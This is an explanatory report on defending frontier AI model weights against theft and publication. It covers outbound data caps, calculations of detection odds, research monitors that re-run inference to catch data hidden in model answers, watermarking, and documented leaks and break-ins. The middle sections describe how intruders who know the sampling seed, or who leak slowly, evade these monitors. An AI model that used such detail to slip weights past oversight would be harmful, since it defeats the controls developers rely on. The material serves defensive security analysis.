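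| Level | What the limit covers | Suggested limit | Allowed per year for 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Data returned to researchers who run their own code on the weights | Less than 1% of the weights' size a year | 10 GB |
| SL4 | All network connections out of the protected system | About 5% of the weights' size a year | 50 GB |
| SL5 | Everything that leaves the isolated network, including disks and paper | 50 GB a month | 600 GB |

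SL5, the most secure level, allows the most data because the limits serve different purposes at each level. At SL3, the limit covers one type of access, and the company must protect other types by different means. At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on every connection. At SL5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, so the company relies more on their judgement than on the data limit.

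The SL3 figures also don't fit together very well. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts:

50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB a year

A thief with one account could take only 12 GB a year, but an intruder who took over all 50 could take 600 GB, or 60% of the weights of a one-terabyte model. The limit is meant to allow only 1%, or 10 GB a year. To stay within that total, each account could receive only about 17 MB a month. A company that adopts individual quotas therefore needs a separate cap on the total.

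RAND also recommends that defenders plan as if the useful size of the weights were no more than a tenth of the file size, because a thief might take a smaller, less precise version or need only part of a model for it to be dangerous. At a tenth, a 5% limit for a one-terabyte model would fall from 50 GB a year to 5 GB. This is a safety margin, and nobody has shown that a tenth of a frontier model would be worth publishing.

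#### Why a physical cap doesn't depend on detection

A limit on outbound data is central to the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The draft puts every system that needs the weights inside a "weight enclave", a small isolated network in a single building, and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave it. The enclave sits within a larger network for the company's other sensitive work, which also has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and approved code runs in the enclave, and staff can't write and run programs there interactively.

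Most other ways of stopping exfiltration depend on recognising it. Software looks for unusual traffic, or a person reads the logs and notices a large transfer at three in the morning. A thief can defeat these methods by making the transfer look normal or by taking over the monitoring system. A physical cap works whether or not anyone is watching, because the connection can't carry more than a fixed amount:

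most data that can leave = cap × time

If the cap is low enough, copying the full weights takes so long that the attempt is hardly worth making, "even if attempts go undetected". The transfer time depends on the cap and the size of the model. The draft leaves each company to set its own cap.

The guarantee holds only if all the data has to go through the capped connection and an intruder can't change the cap through software. For this reason the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Companies that need to move more data than the cap allows have to use encrypted disks. The disks then become the obvious weak point, and their security depends on guards, encryption and two-person approval. The ban could also make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres, which the draft lists as an open question.

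A cap on outbound data slows a theft without making it impossible, so the company has to decide how long a theft should take. Stolen weights lose their value to a rival much sooner than to someone who wants to publish them, so a thief who plans to publish may be more patient. A cap set with competitors in mind could therefore be too high, although a slower theft also gives the company more time to notice.

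#### When the output is larger than the model

Thiergart and colleagues state the main assumption, that the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave the enclave. If they aren't, the company needs other controls. Whether the assumption is true depends on what the model is doing.

Consider the busy server discussed earlier, which generates about 2,650 tokens a second. If a token of English text takes up about four bytes, then:

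2,650 tokens × 4 bytes = 10,600 bytes a second

10,600 bytes × 31.5 million seconds = about 334 GB a year

In a year, one server's answers would total a third of the size of a one-terabyte model, more than six times the 50 GB that the SL4 limit would allow. Compressing the text would reduce this, but a popular service has many such servers. If millions of people use a model, its legitimate output is far larger than its weights, so a cap high enough for the service would also let a thief send out the weights.

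The SL5 draft avoids this problem by assuming the model isn't served to the public. Its main use case is a company that runs its most capable model internally to automate AI research, where a day's work might produce a few results and a plan for the next experiment. The company can further reduce the data leaving the enclave by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before they leave, or moving systems that need a lot of data inside. For models sold to the public, RAND hopes for specialised devices that can run a model but can't output its weights, though it said in 2024 that these still needed development.

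This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they wouldn't get in the way of legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The first view is more plausible for an internal research model, and the second for a busy public service. If so, an unreleased model is easier to protect with output limits than one that anyone can pay to use. An unreleased model may also be the main target for someone who steals weights to publish them.

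A cap on outbound data protects weights only because they are large. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's approach to the methods and know-how behind AI systems and found 44 ways of stealing them. Some of this knowledge fits into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so, as with a model's architecture, no realistic egress limit would prevent its theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

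### What developers say they have done

RAND observed in 2024 that several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published voluntary policies. These policies said that more dangerous models would get better protection, but they didn't yet contain concrete security plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from September 2023, began as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

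In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its next set of protections, called ASL-3. They include limits on outbound bandwidth, approval by two people, formal procedures for changing systems, and control over what software runs on employees' computers. These resemble measures on RAND's lists. The company described them as protection against thieves who don't work for a state, and said that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Its announcement also described how low it expected the bandwidth limits to become, which suggests that they hadn't yet reached that level.

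Anthropic's policy at the time listed hacktivists and its own employees among the attackers it would guard against. For employees, though, it covered only what it called basic insider risk, meaning people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a group that included anyone who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access. Anthropic had therefore not committed to stopping the employees best placed to leak a model. RAND's SL3, which sounds similar, has no such exception. Anthropic's controls may still stop these employees, since two-person approval makes most sense as a defence against people who have access.

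Anthropic rewrote this policy in February 2026, so the 2025 documents record what it promised then and what it said it had built. People have argued publicly about whether it met its own standard, including how the standard applies to staff at partner companies who have physical access to the machines. Outsiders cannot settle that argument from the company's statements.

Other developers have at least been involved in writing stricter rules. Thiergart and colleagues thank the heads of security at OpenAI and at a cloud company that hosts AI systems, Anthropic's deputy head of security, and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, but say this doesn't mean those people endorse the whole document. Nor does it mean that any of these companies follows the standard, and some of the hardware it calls for doesn't exist yet, according to the draft. Company staff know the real systems better than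 anyone else, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the standard requires, which may bias their advice.

Tests can provide better evidence of whether a barrier holds, at least against the methods the testers think of. At SL4, RAND recommends running software that constantly tries to send data out from inside the protected system, and having a team search by hand for ways to remove the weights. Publishing the details of these tests would help thieves, but a developer could still let an independent team run them and report whether the team got the weights out.

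## What calculations and experiments show about moving and tracing weights

Outsiders can't test the theft of weights on a developer's servers, but they can calculate how long it would take to send out a copy, and researchers have tested ways of detecting and tracing a theft on open-weight models. Most of this work assumes an intruder who sends the weights out over a network, so it is a weaker guide to what an employee could do with a disk.

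### How long a copy takes to leave

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

transfer time = file size ÷ rate

Network speeds are usually in bits and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a model that fills one terabyte is eight trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) a second:

8,000 billion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

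| Rate | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

At a gigabit a second, copying a one-terabyte model could finish overnight, before anyone reads the logs. At a megabit a second it takes three months, which gives staff many chances to notice. Under RAND's suggested limits, a full copy would take 20 years at SL4 and 20 months at SL5.

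*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could compress a model's weights and still recover a useful model, so size alone is not a lasting barrier to theft.

### The chance of finishing unseen

Brown and colleagues combine the transfer time with a fixed chance, *p*, that the company detects the intruder on any given day. An intruder who needs *T* days has to escape detection on every one of them:

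P(finishing unseen) = (1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose the daily chance of detection is 1% and the weights leave at a megabit a second. For one terabyte:

0.99⁹³ = 0.39

The intruder would finish undetected about 39% of the time. Moving two terabytes would take twice as long, which would lower the chance to a little over 15%.

The result depends heavily on *p*. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1% a day, because they expect an intruder to adjust their activity to avoid notice. That gives a 91% chance of getting one terabyte out, but at 5% a day the chance falls below 1%. They call their 0.1% figure highly situational, and a company that had measured its own value of *p* would have little reason to publish it. The formula is therefore better for comparing defences than for predicting whether a theft would succeed.

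It also assumes that the chance of detection stays the same however much the intruder sends, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose instead that the daily chance is proportional to the amount sent that day, so that *p = kr*, where *r* is the daily amount and *k* is a constant. A model of size *S* takes *S/r* days, and for small values of *p*:

(1 − kr)^(S/r) ≈ e^(−kS)

The overall risk of detection here doesn't depend on how much the intruder sends each day. Sending the weights more slowly lowers the daily risk but adds enough days to cancel the benefit. Real monitoring probably falls between the two cases. Sending slowly helps the intruder if the system ignores every small transfer, but helps less if it adds up small signs over several weeks.

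Two other assumptions matter more for a thief who wants to publish. The model counts a partial copy as a failure, which seems right, since strangers can't do much with a third of the weights. It also assumes that detection ends the theft, but an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it before the last piece leaves. Defenders would have about two hours to do that if the weights were leaving at a gigabit a second.

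Brown and colleagues leave out anyone who can carry the weights away on a drive, so these calculations barely apply to an employee with permission to make copies.

### Publishing takes one upload

Once the weights are outside the developer's network, the thief can upload them over any ordinary connection, and the developer can't limit the speed. At 100 megabits a second, uploading a one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours. If someone had a 1% chance of stopping the upload each day, the thief would finish about 99% of the time.

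The people who download a torrent then share the work. If 1,000 people end up with the file, the network has moved 1,000 TB in total, but the first seeder may have supplied only 1 TB, or 0.1%. Suppose everyone with a full copy passes one on every 22 hours. The number of copies doubles each time:

2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or about nine days

Some people disconnect as soon as they have the file, and many home connections upload slowly. But downloaders exchange pieces before anyone else has the whole file, which is faster than waiting for complete copies. A torrent fails mainly when the first seeder leaves before the others collectively have every piece.

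We can compare the thief's two transfers by dividing one time by the other. If the weights left the company at a megabit a second, the ratio is:

93 days ÷ 22 hours = about 100 to 1

Under RAND's SL4 limit, copying the weights out would take about 7,900 times as long as publishing them. If the company leaves a gigabit connection open, copying them out takes only a tenth as long as publishing them. The ratio depends only on the two connection speeds, so theft takes longer than publication only if the defender limits the outgoing connection to less than the publisher's upload speed.

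Money gives a more lopsided comparison. Disks and internet connections vary in price, so suppose, generously, that the thief spends $1,000 on both. That is less than a day's rent for a server that could run the model. Compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4:

$78,000,000 ÷ $1,000 = 78,000 to 1

A thief who already owns a computer with enough storage would spend less. Even ten times the assumed cost would discourage few people who had managed the theft.

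### Services that have to send data out

Before Thiergart and colleagues proposed a cap on outbound data, Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that limiting uploads might protect weights even if an intruder completely controlled the servers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, give the example of a single wire that lets out 100 GB a day. Moving a one-terabyte model through it would take at least ten days.

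A busy public service may need to send more than that, so they suggest compressing the answers before sending them. A company could then set a lower limit without cutting anyone off.

The estimates by Brown and colleagues show how much room a popular service leaves. They imagine a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 TB, with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. Ten pages come to about 30 kilobytes:

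100 million users × 30 kilobytes = 3 TB a day

At that rate, the service takes little more than a day to send out as much data as the whole model contains. A commenter on Greenblatt's post also considers it reasonably likely that a developer's total outgoing data is similar in scale to the weights of its best model.

An intruder couldn't use all of that traffic, though, because most of it goes to other people. Brown and colleagues assume that the intruder controls at most 0.2% of the accounts, since more would look suspicious, and that at most a tenth of what those accounts receive could carry stolen data. That leaves 0.6 GB a day:

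3,600 GB ÷ 0.6 GB a day = 6,000 days, or about 16 years

This is reassuring for a service that sends only text. If every user also received an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video each day, the traffic would be about 38,500 times as large, and the time would fall from 16 years to a few hours. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that send finished images, sound and video to users. These inputs are all rough guesses, so the comparison between text and video is more reliable than either time estimate.

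### Checking answers against a trusted server

A company can also check what its servers send. A server running a language model picks each token partly at random, but a computer's random choices follow from a starting number called a seed. If the company records the seed, a second server with the same model can repeat the choices and should produce nearly the same answer. An intruder who sends data out by hiding it in the first server's answers has to change some of those choices, and comparing the two servers' answers can reveal the changes.

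In November 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, described a system of this kind. It logs every request and answer, and an isolated server re-runs a random sample. Checking costs less than answering, because the second server can process a finished answer all at once. The sample can also be small. If one answer in a hundred carries stolen data, about 460 checks give a 99% chance of including at least one:

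1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ = 0.99

Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. They calculated the most data anyone could send without producing a token that the checker would reject. For the 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B, this was less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could leak, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. With a 1% daily chance of detection by other means, the intruder's chance of finishing would fall from 99% to about 13%.

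The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (1%) but the main text gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). If the checker wrongly rejects 0.01% of tokens, about 5% of honest 500-token answers will contain a rejected one. At 1%, more than 99% of them will. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm, so they report no detection delay.

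#### Adding up evidence across answers

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr confirmed in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that even when servers are honest, their output often doesn't match the checker's, mostly because of tiny rounding differences between machines. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of ordinary answers contained at least one token that didn't match, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless.

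Their monitor first measures how often ordinary answers contain mismatches of different kinds. It then keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often such mismatches occur in honest traffic, and *λ* controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The full version averages seven such scores, each for a different kind of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

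The method works like a bet that the server is dishonest. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. Likewise, an honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of ever setting off the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for a bad initial estimate of *q*, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the monitor runs for years.

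They tested it on four open-weight models against two kinds of intruder. One can't see the seed, so it doesn't know which token the checker expects. The other can see the seed and uses it to stay closer to normal behaviour. For each setting, they created 1,000 streams of 250 answers by resampling the same test answers. The last column gives results for three speeds of theft, from slowest to fastest.

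| Model | Seed hidden: median answers before alarm | Seed known: streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

When the seed was hidden, the monitor detected the intruder in every stream and raised no false alarms in the matching honest streams. When the seed was known, it did much worse on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers already differed more from the checker's. Both models use only part of their network for each token, which might amplify rounding differences, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to establish the cause. A company should probably keep the seed on a separate system that an intruder on the main server can't read.

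The missed thefts were very slow. Take a rate of 0.03 bits per token, about the fastest that the monitor missed in every stream:

8 trillion bits ÷ 0.03 bits per token = about 267 trillion tokens

At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, generating that many would cost about $1.3 billion. At that rate, an intruder could steal a password or a short secret, but stealing a large model this way would be extremely expensive, even if the thief shrank it considerably.

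Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned the 2025 rule into an alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. This alarm flagged between 98% and 100% of the honest streams and missed every intruder who couldn't see the seed. The result shows that a company can't use the earlier classifier as an alarm without further work. It doesn't refute the 2025 limit on leakage, because Rinberg and colleagues never claimed that a single token should trigger an alarm.

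Both studies are encouraging for a company that serves a model to the public, although the models tested were all far smaller than a frontier model. The monitor also needs a baseline from a server that nobody has compromised, and may need a new one when the company changes its hardware, its software or the kind of requests it serves. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so at least one person at a likely target considers this route worth closing. Neither method checks backups, engineers' computers or the bags that people carry out of the building.

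### Marks that show where a copy came from

If every barrier fails, the company may still be able to find out where the theft happened by using a forensic watermark, which is a mark hidden in the weights. The company puts a different mark in each copy and keeps a private record of them. When a stolen model appears in public, the company downloads the files, reads the mark and looks up which copy leaked.

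In January 2026, Brown and colleagues reported testing such a mark in one layer of a model, one of the stages through which it processes text. The mark contained 128 bits, enough for about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values, and encoded the time and place the copy came from. They spread the mark across the layer as small changes to randomly chosen weights and added spare bits to correct errors. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip, fast enough for a company to mark every copy it makes.

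Brown and colleagues then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens. This process, called fine-tuning, is a common way to adapt a downloaded model. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits came out wrong afterwards, and the error correction recovered all 128 bits of the mark. That is a good result for a defence that needs few resources, but 1.2 million tokens is little training, and they only assumed that other layers would behave similarly. They also didn't test deliberate removal. A thief who knows about the mark has a strong reason to try, and the experiment doesn't show how often they would succeed.

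The same researchers tried two defences that act before the theft is complete. Retraining a model to make its weights harder to compress helped only modestly. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, worked less well than they had hoped because they found a way to undo it. They concluded that watermarking, the only one of the three that doesn't hinder the theft itself, was the most promising.

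Watermarks in weights are more useful after a public leak than after a secret theft. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for proving ownership, checking this kind of mark requires direct access to the model's parameters. A developer would therefore be able to check weights that a thief has published, but not weights that a spy agency keeps secret.

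Other researchers study how to trace a stolen model when only its answers are visible. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes a mark in the weights that leaves a statistical trace in the text the model writes. Many existing text watermarks depend on software that runs alongside the model, which a thief can leave out. The paper also warns that fine-tuning may weaken marks whose effects are spread broadly across a model's output. The survival of one mark in one short test is therefore weak evidence that other kinds would survive.

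### Why tracing might deter an employee

The mark identifies the copy, but the company still has to find the person who took it. If its records show that 20 people had access to that copy on the day in question, most of them are innocent, and all of them may be if an outsider used an employee's stolen login. The mark is more useful when combined with good access logs, and it can clear everyone who never had access to that copy.

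Even an uncertain trace may put off someone who is considering a theft. A simple model of the decision is that a person holds back when:

chance of identification × cost of punishment > value they place on publishing

Rinberg and colleagues make a similar argument for their random checks. A company doesn't have to catch every attempt if the expected penalty is high enough and it knows who its users are. This argument applies well to employees, because the company knows their names and they could lose their careers or their freedom. A hacker in a country that won't extradite them has much less to fear from a mark that points to a server.

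This only works if employees know that the marks exist. The company could announce that every copy carries one while keeping secret where it is and how to read it. It would also need to be fairly sure that the marks survive tampering, since an employee who learned that they were easy to remove would stop worrying about them.

Tracing, like the threat of prosecution, is less likely to deter ideological thieves who accept punishment than employees who sympathise with the cause but want to keep their jobs. The second group may be much larger.

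If deterrence fails, the mark can still help the company close the gap the thief used, and it may support a prosecution. It can't bring back the weights, because the company can't read the mark until it downloads a public copy, and by then other people can download one too.

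## What documented leaks and break-ins show

Three models have leaked in ways that resemble parts of an ideological weight leak: the startup NovelAI's image generator in 2022, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral language model known as Miqu in 2024. In 2026, outsiders got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, though nobody has reported that they took weights. These cases are useful mainly for showing which barriers people have got past.

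### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, LLaMA did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on each of 20 test tasks. Meta limited access to the weights to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to apply. Those whom Meta approved agreed to a noncommercial licence and received a download link.

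About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). Someone then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to add the torrent link, supposedly to save bandwidth. The request seems meant to mock Meta's application form and is the closest thing to a stated motive in the case, but whoever wrote it may not have been the leaker.

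Nobody had to break into a server. Meta had sent complete copies to people outside the company, who held them lawfully, so the main thing standing between those copies and the public was a promise. The earlier formula for stray copies fits this situation well, because each recipient decides separately whether to keep the promise. Suppose that Meta approved 1,000 people and that each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the files:

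1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A company can vet its applicants carefully and still expect a leak if it approves enough of them.

#### The first few hours

In an interview with The Verge that he later posted online, an independent AI researcher known as shawwn said he had started downloading the torrent. It was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and it delivered the files from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second.

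His account is consistent with the size of the models. At two bytes per parameter, all four come to:

118 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 236 GB

236,000 megabytes ÷ 220 megabytes a second = about 18 minutes

He said he was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour. He then publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours, even though it was the middle of the night. Ninety minutes later, he had put a full copy on another company's storage service and changed his download script to use it. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he assumed that thousands downloaded the model, though he had no count.

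The link might also have identified the leaker. shawwn expected Meta to compare it with its record of issued links, which could have traced the leak as a forensic watermark would, without a hidden mark in the weights. As far as is known, the leaker's name has not become public. Meta may have found the person and kept quiet, or may have found only an account that somebody else had used.

Many early users thought the model was bad. shawwn traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's code, changed a few of them and got far better answers. This is a small piece of evidence about the fourth step, running the model. Having the weights and the official code wasn't quite enough to get good answers, but one experienced person could fix the problem and share the solution with everyone else.

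He is also the best-documented example of someone spreading leaked weights partly out of conviction. He called the leak very fortunate for the world and expected the gains from the technology to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. But he also said he was at a party at two in the morning and found the idea "too enticing" to resist. People who pass on a leaked model may have several motives, and fun is probably a common one. His confidence also rested on his view that the models of 2023 were hard to use for evil without talent and time. That view would be harder to defend for a 2026 model that finds security flaws by itself.

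#### How Meta responded

Meta began requesting removals within days. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had shared a notice about Meta's request to take down a user's copy. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about shawwn's download project (Meta, 2023). Because other users had copied the project, GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. The notice didn't affect the torrent, which had by then been available for more than two weeks.

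In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive that the leak had been predictable (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers the company had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an interface instead of handing over the files. An interface would have made the leak much harder, but it would also have stopped researchers from examining and altering the weights, which is a large part of why they wanted them. Allowing that work meant giving outsiders copies that Meta could not control. The senators acknowledged that a full copy allows research that closed systems don't.

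Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that Meta would continue its open research practices despite the embarrassment of the leak. The senators seemed to doubt that the leak had bothered Meta much, since its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success.

### Miqu

Mistral's leak also began with someone who had been given a copy. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to it on 4chan that day. According to VentureBeat, testers soon found it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. They didn't know who had made it, and some suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately for publicity.

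A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's openly available Llama 2, so that a few customers could start work quickly. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had helped Mistral identify the customer.

The files were small for a frontier model. The Hugging Face page for miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* lists three versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. The largest is about a third of the 140 GB the model would fill at two bytes per parameter. A gigabit connection could transfer the 48.8 GB version in six and a half minutes.

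Mensch's only visible response on the page was to suggest that the leaker "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to have the model removed, and the files were still there about a year later. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it already published many of its models and had better ones on the way.

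The leaker's motive is unknown ("over-enthusiastic" is Mensch's description), but other people gave their views in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Ethical issue(s)*. One user asked the site to remove the model out of respect for Mistral, and warned that leaving it up might discourage companies from sharing their work. Others answered that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. One commenter described keeping it online as a protest against locking important technology in "some corporate vault". The thread is full of jokes, so it is weak evidence of how common this opinion was, but it does show that a leaker can find strangers willing to help.

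One user in the thread claimed that Llama 2 would never have existed without the leak of the first LLaMA. Nobody has shown this, and Meta had favoured open research before the leak. But the claim could encourage someone who hopes a leak will push a company towards openness.

### NovelAI

NovelAI is an online service that writes stories and generates images for subscribers. Its developer, Anlatan, launched the image generator on 3 October 2022 and suffered a data breach three days later. The NovelAI leak is the only one of the three that appears to have started with a break-in, so it is the closest example of theft followed by publication.

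In a copyright notice to GitHub that November, Anlatan (2022) complained about a project that linked to its leaked software and contained some of its internal code. The company said the project's owner had no permission to access the private repository that held the original code, and it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. The notice also listed 23 copies of the project. GitHub gave some or all of the owners a chance to make changes before disabling anything.

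The notice doesn't explain how the original intruder got in, how large the model was or why anyone leaked it. The user it complains about may have had nothing to do with the breach. Several of the project names include "4chan" and "lowvram", a reference to graphics cards with little memory, which suggests that people were adapting the software for ordinary computers less than two months after the breach. A wish to use a paid service for free would explain this at least as well as ideology.

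The NovelAI theft shows that an outsider can steal a company's model and that the public can end up with it. But NovelAI was a small company whose image generator ran on modest hardware, and its defences in 2022 are a poor guide to those of a frontier developer in 2026.

### How far outsiders got in 2026

Intruders have broken into frontier AI companies, but none is known to have reached the model weights.

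#### Use of a restricted model

In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of the model's hacking ability. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reported that Anthropic had shared the model with selected partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, and that the group got in through a contractor's system. Fortune (2026) attributed the group's success to insider access, automated searching and ingenuity.

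The group that gained access to Claude Mythos could only send it requests, and Anthropic could still cut off that access. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026), the company had no evidence that its core systems were affected. The members had met on the chat service Discord and were mainly interested in learning about unreleased models. Such curiosity could plausibly lead to a leak, although there is no sign that they wanted to publish the weights.

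#### OpenAI

In late July, three researchers in India from the security company Hacktron got into some OpenAI users' accounts. They found a weakness in another company's software that ran OpenAI's community forum. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, some of the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees, who had connected them to other services such as internal email.

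The researchers say they went further and had access to an OpenAI code repository less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. OpenAI thanked them, paid them $6,500, and said it had narrowed the permissions involved and revoked the affected logins. It didn't mention the repository in its published statement. Losing source code would be serious, but the code is separate from the weights, and neither side has said the researchers reached those.

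Hacktron used Anthropic's models to do much of the work. One model failed to exploit the flaw, but a newer one, released that same night, succeeded the next day. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimated that he would have needed two to three months on his own. If so, the models made him roughly 20 to 30 times faster. He works for a company that sells AI security testing, so he has a reason to give a high estimate, but even a much smaller speed-up would matter for an ideologically motivated amateur group with little money.

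CBS News argued that if a small company could get into OpenAI in days, an enemy state probably could too. That is reasonable for employee accounts, but getting into an account may not be enough to take the weights. An intruder gets only the account's permissions, and a company may require a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights.

#### Anthropic

In October, Cathedral, a startup that does cyber work for the American military and government, got into some of Anthropic's business systems. It had joined Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Cathedral's staff tried for several days and failed, but its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, then found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026)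 covered the report on 28 October.

TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and messages on Slack, the chat service Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic said the affected systems were a limited set used for sales, human resources and IT, and that Cathedral had not accessed source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day.

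Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to play down the damage. Cathedral had the opposite incentive, since access to the weights would have made its report far more impressive. These opposing incentives make Anthropic's statement about the weights fairly credible. But Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done, and an independent investigation would be better evidence than either company's account.

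The commentator thezvi called this the scariest of the recent hacks and warned that a disaster could follow if companies kept relying on Slack. Although private messages and personnel data wouldn't let anyone download a model, they could help a hostile outsider find unhappy employees, including the kind RAND worries a spy could recruit by appealing to their beliefs.

The most encouraging detail is that monitoring detected some of the activity, but we don't know how much or how soon. "The same day" could mean within an hour or after most of a day, so even a same-day response could come too late to stop a two-hour transfer of the weights.

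### Comparing the cases

The last column lists the barrier that the people in each case got past or ran into, as far as public accounts reveal it.

| Case | Route | Size of weights taken | Motive | Barrier met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Data breach | Not given by Anlatan | Unknown | Access controls of unknown strength |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Copy sent to an approved recipient | About 236 GB for all four models | Unknown, perhaps dislike of the application process | A licence |
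| Miqu, January 2024 | Copy given to a customer | 25.5 to 48.8 GB per version | "Over-enthusiastic", according to Mensch | The customer relationship and a watermark |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's system | None reported | Curiosity about unreleased models | Limits on who could use the model |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Another company's forum software | None reported | Security research and a reward | Account logins |
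| Anthropic, October 2026 | Other companies' business software | None, according to Anthropic | Security research through a reward programme | Business logins, then monitoring |

LLaMA and Miqu are good evidence that people with authorised copies of model weights sometimes publish them. In both cases, the weights leaked through a recipient the developer couldn't supervise. A frontier developer that installs its weights at a customer's or partner's site runs the same kind of risk, and strict rules for its own engineers won't remove it. The two leaks are weaker evidence about those engineers. The engineers may be just as willing to publish, but a company can let them work with the weights without giving them files they can take home.

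The break-ins of 2026 show that skilled outsiders can get into frontier companies, often through a supplier. They are poor evidence about the defences around the weights, because the testers weren't trying to steal a model and had reasons to stop. Hacktron, for example, reported the first flaw immediately. A thief would have kept going, and we don't know whether the next barrier would have stopped them. We also hear mainly about successful tests, so we can't tell from these cases how often attempts succeed.

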